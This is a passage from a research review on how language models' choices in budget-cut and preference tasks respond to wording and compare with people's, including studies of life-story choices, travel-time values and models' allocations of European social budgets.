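| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
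| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The researchers decided in advance to treat a gap as small enough to ignore only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 results with cards, 2 met this standard. Another 6 had gaps below 10 points but confidence intervals that extended past the limit, so their failures reflect uncertainty more than a large effect.

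The cards may have reduced the gap without making the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, which gave models new reasons to choose the safe option when the outcomes were worded as losses. Some cards also described the outcomes both as things kept and as things lost. A fairer test would use cards that favour neither option.

The disease scenario accounts for most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. When Chandramouli and Gernand left it out, neither model's gap exceeded 3 points with cards. The scenario closely resembles the 1981 problem, which the models may have seen in training. Its two versions also leave out different information. One states that 200 people will live but doesn't mention the other 400, while the second states that 400 will die. A cut task can avoid this problem by listing both the kept and the dropped items in every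 version.

The exact wording also mattered. Without cards, each model's gap varied across the original scenarios and two paraphrases, by 7 points for the most stable model and 50 for the least. Two researchers who each test a different pair of sentences could therefore get very different estimates.

None of these scenarios had a budget. The 1981 effect concerns people's willingness to gamble, and cutting the ramp involves no gamble if every outcome on the list is certain. Loss wording could still make a model reluctant to drop an item, but this experiment doesn't test that.

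### Models that reason before answering

All six models in the card experiment answered directly. Models trained to reason before answering seem much less sensitive to whether outcomes are worded as gains or losses. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models three pairs of gambles and compared their choices with those of 360 people. They varied the order of the gambles, described the outcomes as gains or losses, and sometimes asked for an explanation.

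These changes had little effect on the choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a large effect on those of conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of the difference. The ordinary version of Qwen 2.5 7B behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model.

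People were also less sensitive to order and to gain or loss wording than the conversational models were. But the reasoning models chose differently from people. Their choices had correlations of 0.86 or more with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the gamble with the highest average payoff, compared with only 0.14 for people's choices.

This result may also not apply to cuts. A reasoning model can calculate the average payoff of each gamble, which is the same whether the question mentions gains or losses. It can't calculate what to cut from the community centre's list in the same way, because nobody has said how much access is worth compared with safety. A reasoning model would add up the costs more reliably, but it would still have to judge how much each item is worth, and the wording could influence that judgement.

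Two of the scenarios that Chandramouli and Gernand used would be a harder test. In each, the safe option and the gamble keep 200 out of 600 on average, so a model can't choose between them by calculation alone. If reasoning models gave the same answers under both wordings in these scenarios, that would be better evidence that their stability extends to questions of value.

### A vote with two descriptions

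The largest wording effect comes from *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which asked 82 models to imagine voting for A or B. Everyone who votes for A survives, but those who vote for B die if too few others do the same. One version of the prompt describes what happens to "you" and states that choosing A guarantees survival. The other describes what happens to both groups and states that everyone survives if most people choose B.

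Models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first description and 68.8% with the second. The effect varied between developers. Mistral's three models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the share for DeepSeek's models rose only from 25% to 35%.

The researchers call the two versions logically equivalent, and they lead to the same results except in a tie, which neither version fully covers. But the versions differ in several phrases at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. A voter also has to guess how others will vote. If they read the same text, a description that emphasises everyone surviving may make B a safer choice. A model could reasonably respond to that without changing how much it values anyone's life, so the 64.5-point difference is a poor guide to cut tasks, where the result doesn't depend on other voters.

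### Written answers and forms

The form of the answer can also affect estimated preferences. In one small experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of tasks from a set of twelve, which ranged from writing a poem to planning an attack on nuclear power plants. The models replied in free text in one version and had to name an option in a machine-readable format in the other.

The experimenter fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to the choices, with doing nothing set at zero. The same tasks ranked above doing nothing in both formats, but the strengths of some tasks differed between formats by more than sampling error would easily explain.

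The two formats differed in more than layout. In free text, the models could reason and refuse, and they often declined to choose between two harmful tasks, while the structured format required a choice. A separate model also had to interpret each free-text reply and could have made mistakes.

A cut task can separate these causes. Both versions should let the model reason in writing and offer the same option to refuse, but one should then ask for a sentence and the other for a completed form. If the ramp's weight still changes, the layout is a likely cause. Otherwise, the earlier difference probably came from the extra reasoning or the refusals.

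### When the answer should change

Some changes to a prompt give the model a good reason to change its cuts. Suppose the centre's $70,000 comes from a disability charity instead of the city. Dropping the ramp might now go against the donor's wishes or break the terms of the grant. A model that cuts the ramp when the city pays but keeps it when the charity pays may have the same values in both cases. The user profiles in the hotel-room study also gave models a good reason to choose differently, as did its longer descriptions when they added facts about a room.

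A rewording tests for framing effects only if it gives a careful person with fixed values no reason to answer differently. Reordering the list or asking what to "keep" instead of what to "cut" gives no such reason. Changing whose money the centre is spending, what the law requires or what happens to unspent funds could give one. Researchers can study those changes, but shouldn't count their effects as framing effects.

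An existing plan may be arbitrary, or it may reflect signed contracts and knowledge that the prompt leaves out. The researcher can state in every version that the centre has signed nothing and that changing the plan costs nothing. If the model then stops favouring the existing plan, it was probably responding to the possibility of contracts or switching costs. If it still favours the plan, status-quo bias becomes more likely.

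A model may also get a perfect score on a framing test because it ignores the prompt. A model that always drops the most expensive item would cut the ramp under every wording. The test should include at least one change that ought to alter the cuts, such as a note that the centre can't open without a ramp. If the model still drops the ramp, its stable answers are weak evidence of its values.

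## Comparing personal choices with people's

A model can make the same cuts however the task is worded and still drop things people would keep. Researchers can check this only by comparing its choices with people's. Most comparisons so far concern private life, such as how much an hour of waiting is worth or which of two lives sounds better. Only one had people and models cut the same list.

### Three kinds of human reference

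The best way to compare a model's choices with people's is to give people the same task, with the same options and prices. Any difference in the results then can't be due to the questions. But such studies are expensive, and because the choices are usually hypothetical, people may pick whichever option looks more admirable.

Using published estimates from another survey costs less than running a new one, but the comparison is harder to interpret. The other survey may have used different prices or respondents with different experience, like the hotel guests who had already seen the harbour. The published results may also have been in the model's training data, so a close match could reflect memorization.

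People's actual spending has real consequences, but it is often the hardest to compare with a model's choices, because researchers rarely know which alternatives the buyers had. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of dangerous jobs, which tend to pay more but also differ from safe jobs in other ways, so the extra pay doesn't show how much workers value their safety. People also act against their own priorities, for example by not wearing a seatbelt. National budgets raise similar problems.

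### Four ways to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of individual choices on which the model and a person agree. With two options, guessing gives 50% agreement on average. Researchers often report a correlation instead. If people choose each option about half the time overall, the correlation is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, so 61% agreement gives a correlation of 0.22.

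Rank correlation compares the order of two sets of weights but ignores how far apart the weights in each set are. In the community centre example, the ramp had the highest weight (10) and the garden the lowest (3), but the best cut at $70,000 was the ramp. If a second chooser gave the ramp a weight of 30 and agreed on everything else, the two rankings would be identical, but the second chooser would keep the ramp and cut the books and the garden.

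Ratios of weights would show the difference. The ramp is worth about three gardens to the first chooser and ten to the second. Willingness to pay is the same kind of ratio, with money in place of gardens.

All three measures can miss how much people differ. Suppose a researcher asks residents how much of a $100 cut in their household spending should come from restaurant meals. Half say $20 and half say $80, for an average of $50. One model always answers $50, while another answers $20 half the time and $80 half the time. Both match the average, although no resident gave the first model's answer. Both are also off by an average of $30 when predicting a random resident's answer, because the first is always off by $30 and the second is right half the time and off by $60 the other half.

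To tell these models apart, the researcher has to compare whole distributions. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of each answer in the two groups, and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, then:

JS = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Compared with the residents, the first model scores 1 and the second scores 0.

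A score of 0 wouldn't make the second model a good assistant, though. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues, 2025) points out that if 60% of people would buy the greener product, an assistant should find out what its own user prefers rather than buy it 60% of the time.

### Why a model can beat the human ceiling

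People disagree, so nobody can expect a model to predict every choice. Models are usually compared with the human ceiling, which is how well one person's choices predict another's. A model can score above this level, so the name is misleading.

Suppose 70% of residents would keep the ramp and 30% would cut it. Two random residents agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always keeps the ramp agrees with a random resident 70% of the time. If a share *q* of people prefer the more popular option, the model's lead over another person is:

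*q* − [*q*² + (1 − *q*)²] = (1 − *q*)(2*q* − 1)

A chooser who always sides with the majority agrees with people more often than a random individual does, unless people are evenly split or unanimous, in which case the two do equally well.

This chooser doesn't need to share anyone's values. In the next table, three equal-sized groups of residents make three choices between items the centre could afford.

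| | Ramp or books | Inspection or event | Books or garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Ramp | Inspection | Garden |
| Group B | Ramp | Event | Books |
| Group C | Books | Inspection | Books |
| Majority | Ramp | Inspection | Books |

A model that follows the majority agrees with each resident on two of the three choices (67%), while two random residents agree on only 56% of choices on average. But no resident would make all three of the model's choices.

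### Choosing between two lives

Abdel Haq and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of this kind. In March and April 2025, they showed Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. A research assistant had written 28 stories about people's work, families, hobbies and deaths, and the researchers varied some details at random. Age at death ranged from 60 to 90, and household income ranged from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical figure for the person's work. Some stories included a sentence about hardship at work or good health.

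Each participant compared six pairs. Many returned about four weeks later for six more, one of which they had seen before. The researchers weighted the final sample to resemble American adults in age, gender, race, education and income. It contained 29,748 choices by 2,907 people.

They gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time of writing, and told it to answer as an adult American. In one version it replied with a single letter, and in the other it reasoned first. The human results weren't public yet, so the model couldn't have learned them in training. Because GPT-5.4 was answering as an American, its choices show how well it represents Americans, and they may differ from what it would choose for a user by default.

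The table converts the study's correlations into shares of agreement.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Another person | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, single letter | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 68% |
| A chooser who always knows the majority's preference | 71% |
| The same person about four weeks later | 74% |

GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices better than other people did. To explain why, the researchers separated random answers from real differences in preference. They assumed that a person answers at random with probability *ν* and otherwise follows a fixed preference. The correlation between a person's answers when shown the same pair twice is then (1 − *ν*)². The measured correlation was 0.49, so *ν* was about 30% for people. For GPT-5.4, *ν* was 9% without reasoning and 6% with it.

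People agreed with themselves more often than with each other, which suggests that their preferences really differ. The researchers estimate that in a typical pair, 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% prefer the other. Random answers reduce the split to 71–29, which gives the 71% in the table. Without information about the person, no model could match their choices more often than that on average.

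The researchers could then estimate how often GPT-5.4 knew which life most people preferred. Let *r* be the correlation between its choices and people's, and *H* the average share of people in the minority. The estimate is:

*r* / [(1 − *ν* for people) × (1 − *ν* for the model) × (1 − 2*H*)]

For single-letter answers, this is 0.326 / (0.699 × 0.912 × 0.592), or about 86%. With reasoning, it is 92%. Both figures have standard errors of about 12 percentage points and depend on an assumption about how opinion varies from pair to pair. Still, they suggest that GPT-5.4 beat a random person by answering more consistently and usually siding with the majority.

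### Which values matched

The researchers also estimated how much weight people and models put on each detail of a life, then divided each weight by the weight on income to calculate how much income a longer life or an easier job is worth to them. The table shows how far each model's values were above or below people's, and the correlation between its choices and theirs.

| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Value of a longer life | Value of avoiding hardship at work |
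|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, single letter | 0.33 | +44% | −32% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 0.36 | +126% | +75% |
| o3 | 0.36 | +42% | +76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | −31% | −31% |
| o4-mini | 0.30 | +21% | +65% |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | −5% | +20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | −51% | −45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | −72% | +34% |

Abdel Haq and colleagues count GPT-5.4's single-letter answers as matching people's, because neither difference was statistically significant. That reading is generous, because the 95% confidence interval for the value of a longer life runs from about 2% below people's value to 91% above it. GPT-5.4 could therefore value extra years the same as people do, or almost twice as highly. When the model reasoned before answering, it clearly valued a longer life more than people do.

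Reasoning therefore improved the model's predictions of people's choices but moved its values further from theirs. This is possible because one life is clearly more attractive in many pairs, and a model can pick it even with quite inaccurate weights. GPT-4o, a much older model, had the estimated values closest to people's, but it predicted individual choices less well because its answers were more random.

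The evidence is stronger for the stories as a whole. The researchers estimated how much income each of the 28 stories was worth, excluding the details they had varied. When GPT-5.4 answered with a single letter, its values explained 84% of the variation in people's values, and a story worth 10% more to people was worth about 10% more to the model. When it reasoned first, its values explained 58%. GPT-5.4 and Americans evidently favored similar combinations of family, work and community, but 28 stories are too few to show which of these mattered.

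People's answers were too noisy to compare with models' on the value of good health or of being born later. When GPT-5.4 answered with a single letter, the order of the stories affected it about five times as much as it affected people, and in the opposite direction. The estimates account for order, but a user who asks once would still get an answer that depends on it.

### Predicting a particular person

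GPT-5.4's success with the majority didn't extend to individuals. Abdel Haq and colleagues repeated the test after telling the model each participant's age, gender, marital status and number of children. They then added the participant's answers to eight questions about topics such as risk, money and living a long life. When the model answered with a single letter, its correlation with people's choices rose from 0.326 to 0.330 with the demographic details and to 0.356 with the added answers. With reasoning, the correlation rose from 0.356 to 0.360 and then fell to 0.331.

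The information changed the model's choices considerably but didn't make them much better predictions. This matters when a manager or a household wants help making cuts that fit their own priorities. A model that can predict what most Americans would drop may still be wrong about the person it is helping, even when given a description of them.

An earlier experiment gave models much more information. *Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) used data from 522 Koreans in their thirties who had answered 65 questions about their background, education and taste in the arts. Participants had also said whether they would attend a concert and an exhibition at the regular price, whether they would attend if they could choose the price, and how much they would pay. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen2.5 72B then predicted each person's answers about attending and paying.

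The models got both yes-or-no answers right for 33% to 54% of people, depending on the model and the event. They matched the full set of answers for fewer than 5%, but this is a strict test because it includes the exact price. Choi and colleagues found that the models did better at predicting group tendencies, such as whether people with a certain background were willing to pay more. But when the models relied on their own earlier answers, they got the direction of these effects right only 55% to 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Replacing those answers with the person's real ones raised this to between 72% and 86%. All three models are now old, so GPT-5.4's small gains from personal details are better evidence about recent systems.

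### Thirty everyday tasks

Like the life-stories study, Arunasalam and colleagues gave people and models the same tasks, but they reached a more negative conclusion. In August and September 2024, they ran 30 everyday tasks 100 times each on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then gave the tasks to 100 American crowdworkers. All six models differed significantly from people on 21 tasks, and at least one model did on the other nine. The models also differed from each other on 27 tasks.

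Two tasks gave the option of paying more for something other than the product itself. In one, a fruit basket cost $50 at a farmers' market and $45 at a chain store. In the other, a pack of batteries cost $15 from a shop that protected customers' data and $12.50 from one that sold their data. The table shows how often people and models chose the more expensive option, and how often a model would agree with a random participant if the two chose independently.

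| Task and chooser | Chose the more expensive option | Agreement with a random participant |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit basket: people | 76% | 64% |
| Fruit basket: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 76% |
| Fruit basket: the other five models | 0–5% | 24–27% |
| Batteries: people | 70% | 58% |
| Batteries: all six models | 100% | 70% |

All the models in the table differed significantly from people. On the batteries, every model made the majority's choice, which predicts a random participant's choice better than another participant's choice does. The models still differed significantly there because they never made the minority's choice. On the fruit basket, five models chose the option that most people rejected, which is much better evidence that their value weights differ from people's.

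The number of significant differences is therefore a poor guide to how often the models opposed the majority. Both studies can be right because they tested different things. The life-stories study tested whether a model could predict a person's choice, while the everyday-tasks study tested whether a model's answers varied in the same way as people's. A model that answers consistently can do well on the first test and badly on the second.

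Some differences were hard to excuse on these grounds. People calculated an average restaurant tip of 19.1%, close to the American norm of 20%. Gemini's average was 18.9%, but GPT-4o's was 13.1% and GPT-3.5's only 9.0%. Telling the models that they were in the United States raised their tips slightly, but all of them stayed below 20%. In the tasks the researchers retested, changing the order of the options also strongly affected all six models' choices, but no order produced results like people's.

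One task provides some of the missing human data on cuts. In it, a user spends $2,700 a month and wants to save $200. The spending consists of $1,000 for rent, $900 for groceries, $500 for restaurants, $200 for gas, $50 for a church and $50 for an animal rescue charity. The model or the participant suggests where to cut and by how much. Cutting both donations saves only $100, so even someone who places no value on them must also cut something else.

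At least one model's suggestions differed significantly from people's. But the task used only one list and one savings target, so the results can't show how much anyone values the donations relative to restaurants. The task also let people trim each category, so they didn't have to choose between whole items.

The study tested models from 2023 and 2024, so its percentages may not apply to current ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the 30 tasks with their successors.

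### The value of an hour on the road

A study without its own participants can compare a model with published estimates. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (Yan, Liu and Yin, 2025) did this for the value of travel time, which planners use to judge whether a faster road is worth its cost. The study asked GPT-4o to rank 13 routes from a human survey published in 2001. The routes differed in price, travel time and whether there were trucks on the road.

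To estimate the weights, the researchers treated each ranking as a series of choices. The model first picks the best of 13 routes, then the best of the remaining 12, and so on. The logit formula gives the probability of each choice. Dividing the weight on time by the weight on cost gives the value of an hour.

GPT-4o's average was $7.92 an hour. The human survey's inflation-adjusted estimates range from $6.02 to $10.56. Yan and colleagues conclude that the model and people make a similar trade-off between time and money.

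The match is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o's value of time depended heavily on the prices in the question. The original routes charged an average of about $6.60 for each hour saved, and the researchers also tested higher prices, up to $48.50 an hour. For a woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is on a business trip, their regression implies that an hour was worth about $8 with the original prices and $43 with the highest ones. Earlier research that they cite found that people's values also rise with the prices on offer, so GPT-4o may be responding as people do. But using the survey's own prices helped produce a figure close to the survey's results. The researchers adjusted the human estimates for inflation but not the survey's prices, so a fully updated comparison would probably have given GPT-4o a higher value.

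The value GPT-4o placed on time also varied less than people's valuations do. Raising the traveller's wage from $15 to $50 an hour increased the average value of an hour by only 30%, from $6.74 to $8.77. Research on people finds a stronger response to income, which differs between business trips, commuting and other travel. Like people, GPT-4o valued time more on business trips than on leisure trips, but its response to income was almost the same for every kind of trip. A planner who used it to set a toll might get the average value of time about right but misjudge how the toll would affect people on low wages.

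### Being paid for inconvenience

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) did not compare models with people in *Cash or Comfort?*, but they showed how much models could disagree about the same trade-off. They told six models to make decisions for a user and offered money for accepting an inconvenience, such as waiting an extra hour for an appointment. They varied the payment between €0.10 and €1,000 and repeated each offer five times. They defined the price of an inconvenience as the payment a model would accept half the time.

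| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes more for food | Electric shock at half the user's pain limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | Under €0.10 | Over €1,000 |
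| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

Claude's price for an hour's wait was 55 times Gemini's. The models also ranked inconveniences differently. Claude's price was far higher for delayed food than for a painful shock, while GPT-4o's was higher for the shock. At least some of these prices must be far from a typical person's, although the study can't show which. Each price is also the amount a model would accept on the user's behalf, which may be much more than it would pay to avoid the same inconvenience. Hotel guests similarly put a higher price on giving up a harbour view than on gaining one.

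Most of the models sometimes turned down money that came with no inconvenience, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. Cedro and colleagues note that people are also suspicious of free money. More strangely, DeepSeek tended to reject payments of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 for waiting. Asking the models to reason first removed or greatly reduced these refusals in most cases.

Wording also had a large effect. The price GPT-4o put on an hour's wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49 when the user asked for help in the first person. Llama's price rose from €0.96 to more than €1,000 when the researchers wrote the prompt in Chinese. These models are also outdated now, and newer ones that reason by default may not make the same mistakes.

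The evidence from 2026 models doesn't show steady progress towards human values. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over older models in the hotel-room study shrank when the researchers swapped the rooms, and GPT-5.4's values in the life-stories study were further from people's than GPT-4o's.

### How much depends on the model

If models disagree this much, the choice of model could matter more than the wording of the question. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* with nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In their main task, a model received a description of a traveller and a list of 300 American airports, and estimated the probability that the traveller would choose each destination.

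Repeating the same question to the same model soon produced a stable set of five top destinations. Changing the model had a much larger effect. Across 20 traveller profiles, the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama named the same top destination only 30% of the time. The table uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the effects of changing the model and changing the prompt.

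| Change | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Llama 405B instead of 8B | 0.50 |
| Llama 70B instead of 8B | 0.47 |
| Llama 405B instead of 70B | 0.36 |
| Traveller's age | 0.33 |
| Regional airport instead of a hub | 0.31 |
| Traveller's education | 0.26 |
| Adding a traveller profile | 0.13 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model affects the results more than the prompt does. This is clear in comparisons that include the 8B model. The difference between the two larger models is too close to the effects of age and airport type to be sure. The differences between sizes of Qwen and Mistral, from 0.14 to 0.28, are no larger than several of the prompt effects, although the researchers measured the size differences with only one departure airport.

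The prompt changes in the table also give the model new information. A student and a retiree may well prefer different destinations, so a model should respond to the traveller's age. Simple paraphrases had only modest effects. At least for this task, the evidence that the model matters more than the wording is therefore stronger than it appears from the table.

The study has no human data for comparison, so it can't show which model is closest to travellers. The models also output their probabilities directly instead of choosing destinations, so the results are closer to stated values than implicit ones. For cut tasks, the findings are a good reason to test several models on the same lists, since a match between one model and people may not hold even for another size of the same model.

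## Comparing public budgets

Researchers can compare how a model divides public money with budgets that governments have passed. The figures are easy to find, but voters don't choose a national budget as a whole. Surveys and votes on local projects reflect people's choices more directly, though they cover only part of a budget. The models in these studies divide money or points, or pick projects, so none of them has to choose what to cut.

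### Forty-eight budgets for two countries

In April 2026, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain ($390 billion) and Germany ($1.2 trillion). All four models already had successors. The prompt described each country's main problems and listed 72 items in 12 areas, from health to justice. Each model answered six times per country, which gave 48 budgets.

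The researchers compared these budgets with approximate shares based on data from the OECD and the EU's statistics office. The largest difference was in pensions and services for older people, which the models gave an average of 15.3% in Spain and 14.1% in Germany, against a reference share of 40–45%. In Spain, the gap comes to more than $100 billion a year. The models also gave less than the reference to health (18.6% against about 27.5%) and families (5.9% against 9%). They gave more to housing (8.7% in Spain and 8.2% in Germany, against about 2%) and employment (11.2% against 5.5%).

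Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that models reflect public debate more than public accounts. Newspapers write much more about the housing crisis and youth unemployment than about pension contributions. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the list and the prompt could also explain the result.

The average also hides large differences between models, as the shares for pensions and older people show.

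| Model | Spain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.6% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.4% | 13.7% |
| Grok-4 | about 11% | about 15% |
| GPT-4o | 7.9% | 8.0% |

Grok's figure for Spain is derived from the four-model average. In Spain, Claude gave pensions more than three times as much as GPT-4o did, but even Claude's allocation was well below the reference. GPT-4o spread the budget most evenly across the list, while Claude concentrated on pensions and health.

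The researchers had expected American models to differ from the Chinese one, mainly on gender equality and discrimination. DeepSeek did give less to gender equality, but across the whole list its Spanish budget correlated at 0.99 with Claude's, the highest of any pair. The two budgets still differed, since correlation ignores scale, and Claude's share for pensions was nine percentage points higher.

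Some answers varied much more between runs than others. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24%, while Grok gave social inclusion in Germany exactly 5% all six times. The same model's answers could also vary more for one country than for the other. Claude's shares for pensions stayed between 24% and 26% in Spain but ranged from 15% to 26% in Germany.

The models' budgets changed only slightly between Spain and Germany. Claude put pensions ahead of health in Spain and health ahead of pensions in Germany. Grok raised migration's share from 3.4% in Spain to 4.8% in Germany, where the prompt mentioned more than two million refugees. GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed nearly the same budget for both countries. It is hard to judge how much the budgets should have changed, because the paper uses one set of reference shares for both countries. Its figures put Spanish pensions at 12.6%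 of GDP and all Spanish social spending at 26%, so pensions make up about 48% of Spain's social spending, which is above the reference range.

### What the list and the prompt contributed

How the researchers divided the list may explain much of the result. Housing has seven of the 72 items, so a model that gave every item the same amount would spend 9.7% on housing even if it had no preference for housing. The table compares this equal split with the models' averages.

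| Area | Same amount for every item | Models' average | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 6.9% | 15.3% | 40–45% |
| Health | 15.3% | 18.6% | 25–30% |
| Employment | 9.7% | 11.2% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 9.7% | 8.7% | 1–3% |
| Children and family | 8.3% | 5.9% | 8–10% |

Compared with an equal split, the models moved towards the real budget on pensions, health and housing, and away from it only on employment and families. The housing result may therefore show a weak departure from equal shares rather than a strong preference for housing. The budget polls described earlier found that people also like equal splits. Merging the seven housing items into two would be a simple test. If housing's share then fell sharply, the layout of the list probably caused the original result.

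The reference also has no line for education, gender equality, social inclusion, community life, justice, the environment or migration, which hold half of the list's 72 items. Any money that a model gave these areas had to come from the five in the table. Scaling those five to total 100% in both budgets almost closes the gaps in health (31% for the models against 32% in the reference) and families (about 10% in both). Pensions still get about half the reference share, at 26% against 49%. The models' excess grows to 15% against 2% for housing and 19% against 6% for employment. This calculation assumes that the models took money for the other areas proportionally from all five, which nobody has checked.

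The prompt probably mattered too. It named housing as a problem in both countries and, for Spain, youth unemployment of about 28%. A policy expert given a budget and a list of problems may reasonably spend the money on those problems. The models may therefore have spent more on housing because the prompt mentioned it, and how often housing appears in training data may have had little effect.

This explanation also has weaknesses. The prompts mentioned ageing too, but the models still gave pensions far less than governments do. The summary of the German prompt doesn't mention unemployment, yet GPT-4o and DeepSeek barely changed their budgets. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could run the task without the descriptions and then add one problem at a time.

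The prompt didn't include the current budget, so a model had no existing plan to keep or change. Spain can't stop paying most of its pensions next year, and if the prompt had said so, a model might have answered quite differently. The researchers suggest adding the real budget shares to the prompt in future work.

Some answers may also have been incomplete. Each answer was limited to 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that models write in, or about 55 tokens for each of the 72 items. Each item needed a percentage, an amount of money and a sentence or two of justification. GPT-4o gave each pension item in Spain an average of 1.8%. Five such items would make 9.0%, but its reported total is 7.9%, possibly because some runs left items out. The paper doesn't report how many answers covered all the items or added up to 100%.

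The researchers also found that no model regularly gave more than 1% to items such as care for unaccompanied minors or the integration of ethnic minorities, which they interpret as under-representation. But an equal split over 72 items would give each one only 1.4%, and the reference has no figure for these items, so the result can't show whether the models gave them too little.

### Test results that are too large

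To check whether the models really differed, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán applied the Kruskal–Wallis test to each area. The test ranks all the answers together, from the lowest share to the highest, and measures how far the models' ranks differ:

*H* = (*N* − 1) × (variation in ranks between models / total variation in ranks)

*N* is the number of answers. The fraction can't be larger than 1, so with 24 answers per country, *H* can't exceed 23. The paper reports 49.5 for justice in Spain, and its Spanish figures for housing, migration, community life and social inclusion are also above 23.

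The researchers probably counted every item in an area as a separate answer. They compared pairs of models using the Mann–Whitney *U*, which counts how often the first model's answer is higher across all possible pairings of the two models' answers. With six answers per model, *U* can't exceed 36, but the paper reports 555 and 628 for pensions in Spain. With five pension items in each of six runs, each model would have 30 answers, and the limit would be 900.

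Budget items from the same run aren't independent, because a model that gives more to one has less left for the others. Counting them separately makes the sample look larger than it is and usually the evidence stronger. The paper's *p*-values therefore can't be trusted, especially for small areas such as justice, where the reported differences are the most extreme.

For pensions in Spain, the mistake seems to have hidden part of a real difference. Claude's six shares were all around 24% to 26%, and GPT-4o's average and spread rule out any share close to that. If the two models had the same tendencies, six runs from each would separate completely in only 2 of 924 possible arrangements, a *p*-value of about 0.002. The paper reports 0.017, probably because mixing large and small pension items reduced the contrast.

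A corrected test would still apply only to these two prompts. All six runs used the same wording, so they can't show whether Claude would favour pensions as strongly if the list or the description changed.

### What citizens say they want

A model's budget that differs from the real one might be closer to what citizens would choose. Researchers don't seem to have asked Spaniards or Germans to divide a budget among the same 72 items, but people have set priorities for public spending in several surveys.

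The most useful survey comes from *Class and social policy in the knowledge economy*, by Häusermann, Pinggera and colleagues. In late 2018 and early 2019, they surveyed 12,129 people in eight European countries, including Spain and Germany. Participants divided 100 points among six areas where the government could expand social policy: pensions, childcare, higher education, unemployment benefits, help with returning to work, and services for immigrants. The researchers shuffled the areas so that their order wouldn't suggest a ranking.

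On average, people put pensions first, followed by education and childcare, then labour-market policies, and finally services for immigrants. The order was roughly the same in every country, though southern Europeans gave labour-market policies somewhat more weight. For Spain, the models also gave more to pensions than to employment, and of these areas they gave the least to migration. But they gave employment about twice as much as children and families, while people put childcare ahead of labour-market policies.

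The survey's points can't be compared in size with the models' shares, because the points were for extra spending and the models divided the whole budget. The survey also left out housing and health. Even so, its result makes it harder to argue that the models' low share for pensions is what the public wants. Pensions already take the largest part of these budgets, and people still made them the first priority for expansion. The paper also cites a 2016 international survey in which more than 90% of Europeans opposed cutting pensions.

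The same project asked people which areas they would cut first. Between 85% and 90% of participants answered consistently, never making the same area a priority for both expansion and cuts. This is some of the best human evidence on cuts, although participants only stated priorities and didn't have to reach a target. According to the *WELFAREPRIORITIES* entry in SWISSUbase, a Swiss data archive, the project surveyed Germans and Spaniards again in 2020 and 2021. Researchers could give models the same points questions and compare the answers.

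The survey also shows why the limit on points matters. When Häusermann and colleagues asked about each policy separately, between 80% and 95% of working-class and middle-class people supported more spending on pensions, childcare and education, and the two classes hardly differed. When people had to divide points, middle-class people gave more to childcare and education, and working-class people gave more to pensions. These differences averaged only one to four points, but they mostly didn't appear in the answers to the separate questions.

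Many polls don't limit total spending. In YouGov's *Budget Experiment* (2025), half of the Americans surveyed gave their views on 15 federal departments without seeing each one's current funding. For every department, more people wanted an increase than a cut. For housing, 43% wanted more and 15% wanted less, the same direction as the models' excess in Europe. But if people want more of everything, their answers don't show what they would give up.

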